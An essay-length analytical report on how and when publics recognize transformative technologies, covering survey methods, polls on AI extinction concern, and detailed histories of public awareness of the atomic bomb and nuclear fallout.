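# How Quickly Publics Recognize a Transformative Technology, and What Speeds Recognition

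## What public recognition means and how it is measured

Public recognition of a transformative technology means that the public has heard of it, expects it to have large effects and treats it as needing attention. Specialists usually recognize it first. Physicists knew in 1939 that splitting uranium might yield a bomb, and almost everyone else learned of it in August 1945. Engineers were linking distant computers in 1969, about 25 years before the internet became widely known. Epidemiologists had warned of a new pandemic for decades before March 2020, and AI researchers were arguing about machines more capable than people long before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The recognition lag is the time between when informed specialists judge a technology feasible and when the public reaches a specified stage of recognition.

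The length of that lag affects how much say voters have, because companies and governments make many early decisions while few people are paying attention. The lag is hard to measure because "the public knew" can mean several things, and polls on each produce very different results.

### Awareness, understanding, concern and salience

Awareness is having heard of a technology. Understanding is having a roughly correct idea of what it does; surveys often ask people to rate their own knowledge, and some test it. Concern is saying, when asked, that one is worried. Salience is how high an issue ranks against others, which surveys can measure, for example, by asking people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list.

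Voters can think AI threatens humanity without treating it as a top political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), published by the American online magazine The Argument, reports the magazine's survey of 3,008 registered voters, which ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the survey, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the whole sample thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two.

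If 27% of voters think AI will probably end humanity and 25% think so without ranking AI highly, then about 2% both expect extinction and rank AI highly. That is fewer than one in ten of those who expect extinction. Most of the 6% who ranked AI highly therefore probably had something else in mind, such as jobs. A newspaper could accurately report this poll as showing either that a quarter of voters expect AI to end humanity or that hardly any voters care about AI. The 27% figure measures expectation rather than concern, and people can expect something without worrying about it.

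Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect in their own lives. That may be right, but the poll results also fit more ordinary explanations. Some of the 27% may have heard the question for the first time that day, and others may believe their answer but think no politician can do anything about it.

Figures from the polling company Gallup show the same pattern. In September, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Gallup's running table, *Most Important Problem*, shows that 1% of Americans named "advancement of computers/technology" as the country's leading problem that month.

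### Four dates for each case

Comparing a bomb with a virus or a chatbot requires the same markers for each. Four dates serve the purpose.

| Stage | The date when | Evidence | Usual difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | informed specialists judge that the thing can be done | papers, letters, official reports, surveys of experts | specialists disagree, and "can be done" has several meanings |
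| Awareness | half of adults have heard of it | questions on what people have heard or read | pollsters start asking too late |
| Expectation | half of adults expect serious effects | questions on likely effects | small changes of wording move the answer |
| Salience | at least a tenth of adults name it as a leading problem | open questions on the most important problem | the subject disappears into a broader category |

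The cut-offs of one half and one tenth are conventions, and others would give different dates. The cut-off for salience is much lower because answers to open questions are spread over many subjects. In mid-June 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026), an American polling outlet, asked 2,000 registered voters an open question about the most important issue, and 31% named the economy, 12% politics and 8% immigration. Immigration had been at 10% in mid-April. A subject near the cut-off can cross it through sampling error alone, so dating salience requires more than one poll.

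The feasibility date is always open to dispute. "Feasible" may mean that no law of nature forbids the technology, that somebody has a workable design, or that a government could pay for it within a few years, and for the atomic bomb these judgments came in different years. The date also depends on whose judgment counts. The lag before public recognition is longer if feasibility is dated from the earliest pioneer who proved right than if it is dated from a consensus of the field. Hindsight favours the pioneer, because equally confident pioneers who proved wrong are forgotten. For AI, *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) points out that experts can disagree about what counts as AI, which makes it hard for them to agree on the year it became feasible. A range of years, with a reason for each end, is about the best anyone can give.

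The other three dates can be measured only if someone commissioned the right polls. No pollster in 1943 could ask Americans about a secret bomb. With technologies that are not secret, the more common problem is that the first poll is taken after the threshold has passed. It finds well over half of adults aware, and the date can only be recorded as "some time before this". Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI, the earliest from 2014, and found that many surveys assumed respondents were familiar with AI and never asked. Pew Research Center's repeated question on how much Americans have heard about AI is an exception. At the start of 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running American tracker of attitudes to AI, whereas a German project had interviewed a thousand people a month between 2020 and 2024. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried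 about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) lists two repeated series by the polling firm YouGov among the few sources that show change over time, and the one on job automation begins only in January 2021. Because the series are so short, many dates can be given only as an interval between two polls.

### How the question shapes the answer

A closed question offers a list of answers, while an open question asks people to supply their own. The two formats can produce very different answers, even on subjects that everyone knows. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes an experiment after the 2008 presidential election, in which pollsters asked voters what one issue had mattered most to them. The economy was chosen by 58% of those who heard it in a list of five issues, but named by only 35% of those who heard no list. Without the list, 43% gave an answer that was not among the five,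 compared with 8% of those who heard it. The effect seems especially strong for technology. In one well-known comparison, people seldom volunteered the invention of the computer as an important event of the twentieth century, but many chose it from a list.

A question about a single danger prompts respondents even more strongly, because they don't have to weigh that danger against others. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That figure and Gallup's 1% can both be right, but only Gallup's is evidence of salience, because Quinnipiac named the danger and Gallup left respondents to think of it themselves.

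*Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) found in an experiment that, on balance, answers to open questions reflect what matters to people rather than just what was in the news that day. But earlier questions can influence these answers. According to Pew Research Center, respondents are much more likely to mention a topic in an open answer if closed questions about it came earlier, so Pew puts open questions near the beginning of its own surveys. A survey about AI that ends by asking for the country's biggest problem will probably overstate how many people would name AI unprompted.

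Gallup (2026) asks "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sorts the answers into categories. A worker who fears that a chatbot will take her job may say "jobs", and someone sorting the answers would reasonably file that under unemployment. The technology category also covers more than AI. Napolitan News Service (2026) sorts its open answers with an AI tool, and its June results have no separate line for AI, only an "other" category at 6%. This sorting probably makes the salience of AI look lower than it is, though hardly by enough to raise AI from 1% to 10%.

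Question wording can change poll results even when the format stays the same. Pew Research Center found in January 2003 that 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Whether polls find that a majority fears extinction from AI, and how large a majority, also depends on such details. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that YouGov asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely. Eight months later, The Argument's figure was about half that. Wording, including the number of degrees of "likely" offered, is a more likely explanation than a real halving of concern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*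 shows concern rising from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, and barely changing among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The samples also differ, since YouGov surveyed adults and The Argument surveyed registered voters, and opinion may have changed between the two polls.

This is a serious problem for the expectation stage, since one poll would put the date before October 2025 and the other would leave it in the future. It is reasonable to follow a single question over time and to treat levels from different pollsters as only loosely comparable. Even a single question can give a misleading trend if the survey method changes. Pew Research Center moved its American surveys from telephone interviews to an online panel between about 2014 and 2020, and some of its trends shift abruptly there, particularly on sensitive subjects and on questions where people on the telephone had volunteered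 "don't know". *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) had already reviewed most of these effects, so pollsters who mix wordings today should know about them.

### Who answers

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, usually by joining a web panel that pays them a little, and the pollster weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and education. Weighting can correct for traits the pollster has measured, but not for an unmeasured one, such as an interest in technology, that makes people more likely both to join a web panel and to have heard of AI.

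Two American surveys from June 2026 illustrate the trade-off between speed and sampling quality. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute (AIPI), surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels in two days and weighted them by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether they had passed attention checks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a probability panel and took almost five weeks to complete 1,320 interviews. An earlier wave in February and March put the same core questions to 1,330 people, so the results can be compared over time. The quick poll is better for measuring the reaction to an event, and the slow one for estimating what share of adults has passed a threshold. Much published work on AI meets neither standard. Among 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had sampling information, 18%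 used probability samples, 39% used quotas or weights, and 43% recruited people online and made no adjustment.

Where polls are missing, researchers count searches or newspaper articles. Both counts are cheap, available daily, and good at showing when attention jumped. Google's public search data start in 2004, too late for nuclear weapons or the spread of the internet. They measure interest relative to a peak, not the number of people who searched, and they don't distinguish people who searched out of fear from students doing homework. Article counts reach back much further, but they measure what editors printed. Neither count can establish that half of adults had heard of something, so both are better for dating a surge in attention than a stage of recognition.

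### Opinions that people do not have

Some survey respondents answer questions about things they have never considered, and the American political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "nonattitudes". He compared the answers that the same people gave in interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The correlations over two years were only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. Converse did not believe that so many people had changed their minds, and concluded that many had no settled view and picked an answer more or less at random. Critics replied that vague questions produce the same instability in people who do have views. The dispute has never been fully settled, but pollsters can produce clear cases of nonattitudes by asking about an issue they have invented. *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010) reports that a significant minority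 of respondents give an opinion on such issues.

The obvious remedy is to offer "no opinion" as an answer. But *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) argues that this option also gives people with real views an easy way to avoid working out their answer.

Survey questions about human extinction from AI seem likely to produce nonattitudes, because the idea is remote, abstract and alarming, and the pollster supplies it. A high figure on such a question is still useful, because it shows that people do not find the idea absurd when asked about it. That would matter a good deal if an event brought the idea to everyone's attention at once. But the figure is weak evidence that people had already been thinking about it. Surveys that ask people to name possible causes of extinction themselves are a better test of that.

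### Limits of the comparison

Nuclear weapons, the internet, pandemics and AI are only four cases, too few for statistics. They are also not independent, because people who had lived with the bomb brought that experience to later technologies. News also travelled differently each time, by newspaper and radio in 1945 and by smartphone in 2020, so a shorter lag in recognition may be due mostly to faster media rather than to the technology.

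The choice of cases introduces a bias that more polling cannot correct, because all four were chosen for having proved important. A fair account of whether the public is slow would also include alarms that came to little, such as the swine flu of 1976. A public that ignores most expert warnings may be filtering them sensibly, even if it occasionally misses a real threat. Four cases in which the specialists were right cannot show how often the public was right to ignore a warning.

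Most of the polls are American, and Americans are not typical. This problem is worst for measures of salience. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) was the first global survey of what people consider their own country's leading problem, with answers from 107 countries. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) noted that Americans put politics first and that only eight other countries did the same. The date an issue became salient in American polls therefore applies only to the United States, and most other countries have no earlier series to compare it with.

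A pandemic is a threat, not a technology. It is usually not invented, nobody profits from adopting it, and it can go from a rumour to the main subject of conversation in weeks. For pandemics, feasibility has to mean the date when specialists judged that a new pathogen could spread around the world. That could be the date of the general warning, which is decades old, or of the judgment about a particular virus, which may be a few weeks old. The lag from the general warning resembles the lags in the other cases, while the lag from the later judgment is closer to a test of how fast people react to a specific danger.

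## Nuclear weapons from the discovery of fission to the first polls, 1939 to 1947

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that the products included barium, an element little more than half as heavy. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy, and Frisch called the process fission. If each split also freed a few neutrons, these could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. By April 1939 experiments in Paris and New York had detected the extra neutrons. Most of this appeared in print at the time, and newspapers reported much of it.

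### Fission in the press, 1939 and 1940

Americans first heard of fission because a reporter, Thomas Henry of the Washington *Evening Star*, happened to drop in on a physics conference in January 1939 where the leading physicists Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi described the discovery. His story ran on the front page two days later, and the Associated Press spread it across the country. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, followed the coverage through the rest of the year. The first article they found that connected fission with explosives appeared on 11 February in *Science News Letter*, which told its readers to discount prophecies that the experiments might blow up the world. By then the subject was familiar enough for the comedian Fred Allen to joke about a customer who might want half an atom.

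At the end of April, physicists argued about a bomb in front of reporters. Bohr told a meeting in Washington that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235, the rare, light form of the metal, could destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. About a week later William L. Laurence, a science reporter for *The New York Times*, wrote that a tiny amount would blow a hole 100 miles across and wipe out New York City. He exaggerated wildly, since the first bombs could each destroy about three square miles of a city. People outside the United States read about the idea too. In July the Greymouth Evening Star's *The Mighty Atom* (1939) explained the chain reaction to readers in a small New Zealand town. Lyon's *Source of Power* had already quoted a scientist in London's *Sunday Express* who thought the new power "too great to trust humanity with".

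Laurence wrote about uranium-235 on the front page of *The New York Times* in May 1940, and in September he published "The Atom Gives Up" in the *Saturday Evening Post*, one of the country's most popular magazines. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the article was accurate enough that in 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the secret American bomb programme, ordered libraries to report anyone who borrowed it. O'Neill's *Enter Atomic Power* (1940) appeared in *Harper's*. In May, Science News ran the headline *Will Atomic Power Release Come as Gigantic Explosion?* (1940). Two months later, *Scientific American* reassured its readers with Copperud's *Is Atomic Energy Nearer?* (1940), whose subtitle said that physicists were talking down "Some Fabulous Claims".

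### Silence, censorship and "Deadline"

Physicists were the first to restrict what was published about fission. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, began urging colleagues to withhold their results, but a French team published anyway and the effort collapsed. Efforts to withhold results succeeded in the United States from mid-1940. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* describes how journal editors sent papers they were unsure about to a committee of physicists, which advised them whether to publish. Science reporters noticed that their sources had stopped talking. In August 1941 O'Neill, then president of the National Association of Science Writers, complained that "no scientist dares discuss what he is doing".

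Formal censorship of the subject came later and was voluntary. On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, director of the Office of Censorship, asked 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing, uranium or a list of other elements. The New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017) reports that Manhattan Project staff had counted 77 violations by September 1944. Editors could also learn from the request which subjects mattered. Gerard Piel, then a journalist at *Life*, took the telegram "as a reading list", according to Scientific American.

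The best-known breach was a short story, "Deadline" by Cleve Cartmill, which *Astounding Science-Fiction* published in March 1944. In it, an agent of the "Seilla" lands behind the lines of the "Sixa" to destroy their uranium-235 bomb. John W. Campbell, the magazine's editor, had supplied the physics in letters to Cartmill. An Army counter-intelligence officer visited Campbell's office, and another investigator had Cartmill's postman question him about the story. The facts in the story turned out to be public already, but according to the New York Review of Science Fiction, the Army objected that Cartmill and Campbell had gathered them in one convenient place.

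The same month, the *Cleveland Press* published an article that was potentially more useful to a spy. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reproduces it. The reporter had come across the secret laboratory at Los Alamos while on holiday in New Mexico. He named its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and passed on local reports of explosions. Neighbours guessed that the laboratory was working on chemical weapons, ordinary explosives or a beam that would stop aircraft engines. Libraries held five years of articles about atomic bombs, but the reporter recorded nobody connecting them with the famous physicist, the guarded town and the explosions.

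### Why open information produced so little recognition

We have no polls about atomic bombs from before August 1945, so we can only infer how many Americans had heard of them. Badash and colleagues concluded that any literate layman in 1939 could have learned from what was in print that such weapons were conceivable, but this doesn't establish how many did. Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, argues that years of science journalism and science fiction had "primed" people to see the bomb as the start of a new era when the news came. That seems right for people who followed science, though very few of them may have expected a bomb during the war.

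Newspaper readers had good reason not to expect an atomic bomb, since the people best placed to judge doubted it too. In April 1939 Bohr told colleagues that making one "would take the entire efforts of a country". The project did become a national effort, which by Wellerstein's estimate eventually needed the labour of nearly 1% of the civilian workforce. Most nuclear physicists in 1939 thought a weapon, if it was possible at all, would be a job for the next generation. As late as April 1941 James Conant, the president of Harvard and a leader of American war research, doubted that uranium research deserved more of the country's few able scientists.

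By 1939 a true report about uranium also looked much like the false ones readers had seen for a generation. In 1903 the British chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives awaiting a detonator, and in 1914 the novelist H. G. Wells wrote of cities destroyed by "atomic bombs". For almost as long, newspapers had been promising that the energy in a glass of water would drive a ship across the Atlantic. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, dismissed talk of using atomic energy with the means then available as "moonshine". The historian Spencer Weart argued in *Nuclear Fear* (1988) that images of atomic paradise and atomic doom were in circulation decades before anyone knew of fission.

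The timing of the secrecy made this worse. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both then in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, not the tons estimated earlier. British work based on this calculation won over the American research leadership in 1941. By then specialists had stopped discussing the subject in public. Because their published doubts were still available but their change of mind was a military secret, an attentive reader in 1943 would have had an out-of-date picture of what they believed.

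### What insiders argued in 1945

Scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago thought hard about the public, although they could not speak to it about their work. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a group advising the government on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. A group led by the physicist James Franck then formed its own committee (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). On 11 June, in *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as a few citizens aware of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

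The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep the bomb secret for long. Scientists abroad knew the basic physics, the Soviet Union would probably find its own uranium, and a larger American arsenal would not prevent a surprise attack on American cities. Only international control could give lasting protection, and other countries would be slow to trust a nation that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. Even if control was hopeless, it considered early use a mistake because it would start an arms race that the United States had good reason to delay. The report acknowledged that further research might lose funding without a demonstration, and that other governments might already know the secret. It guessed that another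 country would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.

The committee predicted American opinion less accurately. Polls had shown that the public opposed using poison gas even to shorten the war, and Franck and his colleagues thought people who understood atomic explosives might well object to those too. They were certain that Americans, once they knew what nuclear weapons could do, would support every attempt to make their use impossible.

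On 17 July 1945, the day after the first test explosion, Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues signed with him. The petition opens with "Discoveries of which the people of the United States are not aware". Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before Hiroshima. *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 newspaper report, says the official papers on the dispute stayed classified until the 1960s. Ptak (2008) reports that in a July 1945 poll of 150 project scientists, 72% favoured some form of demonstration first and only three people wanted the bomb left unused.

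The boundary between insiders and everyone else was less sharp than these documents suggest. The History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* notes that some 130,000 people worked on the bomb, most without knowing what it was. It also repeats Wellerstein's remark that an atomic super-weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. But nobody who knew about the weapon could raise the question of its use in a newspaper, in an election or on the floor of Congress.

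### August 1945 and the first polls

Truman announced the bomb on 6 August 1945, within hours of the attack on Hiroshima, and it dominated newspapers and radio for weeks. Gallup soon asked, "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?" In the table in Gallup (2005), 85% approved, 10% disapproved and 5% had no opinion. The table dates the poll to 10 to 15 August, but Gallup elsewhere attributes the result to a poll of 24 to 29 August, after Japan had announced its surrender. In the later poll, 69% called the development of the bomb a good thing and 17% called it a bad thing.

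Neither question measured awareness. Some people may have answered without having a real opinion, so the share who had missed the news may differ from the 5% who gave no opinion. Still, with so few people undecided, the great majority probably knew what had happened.

In September the National Opinion Research Center asked people what they would have done with the atomic bomb if the decision had been theirs. According to Pew Research Center, 44% would have bombed one city at a time, 23% would have wiped out cities in general, 26% would have bombed a place without people, and 4% would not have used the bomb. By comparison, 72% of project scientists had wanted a demonstration. Timing explains part of this apparently wide gap between insiders and the public. The scientists answered in July, when the war might have gone on for months, and the public answered in September, when the bombing appeared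 to have ended it.

The same problem complicates judging the Franck committee's prediction. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) concludes that Americans in 1945 had no ethical taboo against killing enemy civilians with nuclear weapons and preferred whatever would win the war and save American lives. The polls fit that conclusion. But the committee was writing about a public "enlightened as to the effect of atomic explosives", and the public of September 1945 had seen photographs of a mushroom cloud but heard little about burns or radiation sickness. In Japan the American occupation imposed a press code, and Literary Hub's *After Hiroshima and Nagasaki* quotes a doctor there who believed it was meant partly to hide the bomb's cruelty from the world.

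Few Americans saw the atomic bomb as the country's main problem. In October 1945, about ten weeks after the bomb was announced, Gallup asked what would be the most important problem facing the country during the next year. Jobs came first with 42%, followed by strikes and labour troubles with 32%. Only 2% named control of the atomic bomb, and another 7% said working out world peace. Even if everyone who named peace was thinking of the bomb, the total would be only 9%. The phrase "during the next year" may have led people to name immediate troubles, and millions of soldiers were coming home to look for work.

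### Near-universal awareness and little worry

The fullest evidence comes from national surveys that a committee of the Social Science Research Council planned. Interviewers questioned people in June and August 1946, before and after the Navy's atomic tests at Bikini in the Pacific, to see whether the tests changed opinion. Each round combined a conventional poll with an "intensive" survey, in which people explained their answers. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) reported both parts, and a book, *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (Cottrell and Eberhart, 1948), brought the findings to a wider readership.

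Eberhart (1947) summarized the intensive interviews for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. By August 1946, 98% of adults had heard of the bomb, including some who had never heard of the United Nations. Nearly everyone stressed its destructive power. Many were surprised that the Bikini bombs had not sunk more ships, but they still believed the bomb was unlike any other weapon.

Interviewers asked Americans how worried people in the country were about the bomb, and then "How about yourself?" Half said they were not worried at all, many others said they were worried very little, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Just one in seven of those who were not worried said they felt safe because of the American monopoly on the bomb, an expected defence against it, or something similar. Most accepted that there was a danger but said that they could do nothing about it or that it was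 somebody else's job. One, who was earning a dollar a bushel picking apples, said "Let it come," and another said "I let the government worry about it."

These answers call for caution because people sometimes misjudge why they feel as they do, and some may have been reluctant to admit fear to a stranger. Eberhart thought that a sense of security from the monopoly played some part, but a smaller one than the general habit of ignoring problems outside daily life. Leaving atomic policy to the government was not foolish in 1946, when ordinary citizens had no obvious way to affect it.

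The public had absorbed what experts were saying about how soon other countries could make a bomb, but not what they were saying about defence against it. Most people who ventured a guess thought other countries would not take very long. Only 2% said never, and 5% said ten years or "a long time". A quarter agreed with the experts that there was no defence, while well over a third expected the United States to develop one before other countries had the bomb, reasoning that scientists clever enough to invent the weapon could invent a defence against it.

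The facts that people did accept had little effect on their views of policy. A third could not say, even in the vaguest terms, what the United Nations was for. Among the rest, an overwhelming majority opposed giving the UN control of the bomb. Most of these opponents took the proposal to mean handing a secret to foreigners, even though many had just said that foreigners would soon work it out. Eberhart concluded that people can accept a fact without using it in their thinking, and doubted that repeating the facts would help much.

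### Attempts to deepen understanding

Six days after Hiroshima, the US government released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official account of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, partly to mark out what scientists could now discuss. It became a bestseller, but it was mainly useful to people who already knew some physics. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes a group who combined it with published research to write a technical book on the bomb, which alarmed the authorities. Few ordinary readers learned from Smyth's account directly. In the 1946 survey, fewer than 1% said they had got most of their information about the bomb from books, while a very large majority had read about it in newspapers and heard about it on the radio.

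Veterans of the Manhattan Project also tried to reach the wider public. Within months of the war's end they founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Federation of American Scientists. They lobbied Congress while it was drafting the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, toured the country giving talks, and published the pamphlet *One World or None* (1946), with essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer and Szilard, among others. They argued that the secret of the bomb could not be kept for long and that there was no defence against it, so international control was the only safe course. By the August survey, most people with an opinion accepted that the secret would not last, a minority accepted that there was no defence, and hardly anyone had concluded that international control was the only safe course.

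The historian Paul Boyer, in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), criticized the scientists for trying to frighten people into supporting world government, with maps of what one bomb would do to an American city. He argued that when relations with the Soviet Union broke down, the fear they had encouraged helped justify keeping ahead in atomic weapons. Eberhart's interviews partly support this, since distrust of Russia was already widespread in 1946 and was one of the reasons people gave for guarding the secret. The interviews fit less well with the idea of a badly frightened public. Boyer drew largely on magazines, sermons, films and speeches, and the people who produced these thought about the bomb far more than the apple picker did.

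*The New Yorker* devoted its entire issue of 31 August 1946 to John Hersey's "Hiroshima". Hersey followed six survivors through the explosion and the weeks after it, in unemotional prose and with almost no argument. The issue sold out, newspapers reprinted the text, the ABC radio network had actors read it aloud over four evenings, and the book has stayed in print. Many Americans first learned from Hersey's account what people in Hiroshima had experienced, more than a year after the bombing.

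The effect of Hersey's "Hiroshima" on opinion is hard to establish. The second round of the national survey took place in August, just too early to measure it. Critics of the bombing had by then gained enough ground to worry some of those responsible, and in February 1947 Henry Stimson, the former Secretary of War, published a long defence of the decision in *Harper's*. That is evidence of concern among the elite, but no poll seems to have compared Hersey's readers with other people or measured worry before and after. Eberhart, writing nine months after "Hiroshima" appeared, still saw no sign that the public was preoccupied with the bomb. She expected that only "a threatening incident" would change this, and one came in 1954 with the fallout from a hydrogen bomb test.

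### The four dates

| Stage | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Spring 1940 to December 1942 | The Frisch-Peierls calculation at one end, Fermi's first controlled chain reaction at the other |
| Awareness | August 1945 | Only 5% had no opinion on the bombing in Gallup's August poll; 98% had heard of the bomb a year later |
| Expectation | Between August 1945 and August 1946 | Near-universal belief in the bomb's exceptional power in the 1946 interviews |
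| Salience | Not reached in October 1945, and no sign of it by 1947 | 2% named control of the bomb as the leading problem |

The expectation date is the least certain, because it rests on what people said the bomb could do, and many of those people did not expect it to affect their own lives. The feasibility date is the spring of 1940, because nobody had shown before then that a bomb could be small enough to be worth building. A case could also be made for 1939, when physicists agreed that a chain reaction was conceivable, or for 1933, based on Szilard's work.

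The lag before public awareness was a little over five years from then, and two years and eight months from Fermi's experiment. Almost all of the public then learned of the bomb within days or weeks. The government decided when that would happen, so the lag reflects how long the bomb took to build and use, and is a poor guide to how fast people can learn.

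## Nuclear fallout, the test ban and the return of nuclear fear, 1954 to 1983

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers had expected a force equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but the explosion reached 15 million, roughly a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. It sucked up pulverized coral, which mixed with radioactive debris and drifted east. Hours later the debris fell as white ash on more than 200 islanders, some American weather staff, and the 23 crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat about 85 miles away.

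Americans had known the bomb since 1945 mainly as a weapon that would flatten and burn an enemy's city. Fallout, the radioactive material that returns to the ground after a nuclear explosion, could harm people in peacetime and far from any target. The heaviest particles land within about a day. A hydrogen bomb also throws fine particles into the stratosphere that come down all over the world for years. Some contain strontium-90, which takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. The body treats it like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows' milk to children's bones, where its radiation can cause cancer.

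Specialists knew much of this before Bravo. Fallout from the first atomic test had burned cattle in New Mexico in July 1945, and by 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, was secretly studying strontium-90 around the world. There was also some public debate, and *A Voice of Conscience* (Fazzi, 2015) describes Eleanor Roosevelt's part in popularizing it between 1950 and 1954. But newspapers did not yet have a victim to write about.

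### The Lucky Dragon in Japan and America

The *Lucky Dragon* reached its home port on 14 March with its crew burned and sick, and a Tokyo newspaper broke the story two days later. Inspectors found radioactive tuna in the markets, and fish prices collapsed. In May, women in Suginami, a district of Tokyo, started a petition against hydrogen bombs. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. By August 1955 the petition movement had collected more than 30 million signatures, equal to about a third of Japan's population.

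A petition measures opinion less reliably than a poll, since people may sign to oblige a neighbour. But a third of the country signed, which is hard to explain by politeness alone. Japan had also suffered two atomic bombings, and the American occupation, with its censorship, had ended only in 1952. Most households bought fish, so a remote test could contaminate food sold in their local market.

Americans reacted more slowly. The Eisenhower administration held news conferences and showed a half-hour film of an earlier hydrogen bomb test on prime-time television. The Atomic Energy Commission did not publish a detailed account of fallout until February 1955, nearly a year after Bravo. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) mentions radioactive rain on Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90 in wheat and milk in 1959, the year the *Saturday Evening Post* ran a two-part feature called "Fallout: The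 Silent Killer". In 1957 campaigners founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. One of its advertisements showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a little girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried."

### What the polls found

Hazel Erskine compiled many of the period's poll questions for *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1963, and Eugene Rosi analysed opinion on testing and fallout in the same journal in 1965. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, re-examined the subject using 42 national and 18 state polls. The results below come from his collection, except the 77% figure, which Boyer took from Rosi.

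| Date | What pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Call off the remaining hydrogen bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead |
| March 1955 | What does the "fallout" of an H-bomb mean? | 17% correct |
| March 1955 | Continue American hydrogen bomb tests, or stop now? | 80% continue, 15% stop |
| April 1957 | Is there real danger from the fallout of present tests? | 52% yes |
| Late 1959 | Extend the agreement with Russia to stop testing? | 77% yes |
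| March 1960 (Minnesota only) | Would starting tests again this year be a good idea? | 51% poor idea, 28% good idea |
| November 1961 | What does the "fallout" of an H-bomb mean? | 56% correct |
| November 1961 | Is there enough fallout in the air now to endanger people? | 61% did not think so |

The share of Americans who could explain fallout more than tripled in under seven years. Graham calls this the largest gain in public knowledge on any nuclear or arms control subject. Many people had heard the word well before they understood it. In another survey, in April 1957, two-thirds of respondents had heard of fallout, but only 27% of all respondents could give any facts about it.

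Knowing more did not turn most people against American tests, because they did not want the United States to stop first. Most were willing to give up testing if the Soviet Union did too. In March 1955, interviewers asked the 80% who wanted tests to continue whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia, to agree to stop, and 62% of them said yes. If the 15% who already wanted to stop would also have accepted a treaty, about 65% of the public favoured a mutual ban.

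This distinction explains results that otherwise look contradictory. The 77% in late 1959 endorsed an agreement with Russia that was already in force. In September 1961, after the Soviet Union broke the pause, 89% of Minnesotans approved of resuming American tests. Rosi saw the split between the two questions but, according to Graham, still judged opinion to be volatile. Graham's reading, that people held to one condition while Soviet behaviour changed, fits the results better, although a politician reading one poll at a time would still have seen opinion swing.

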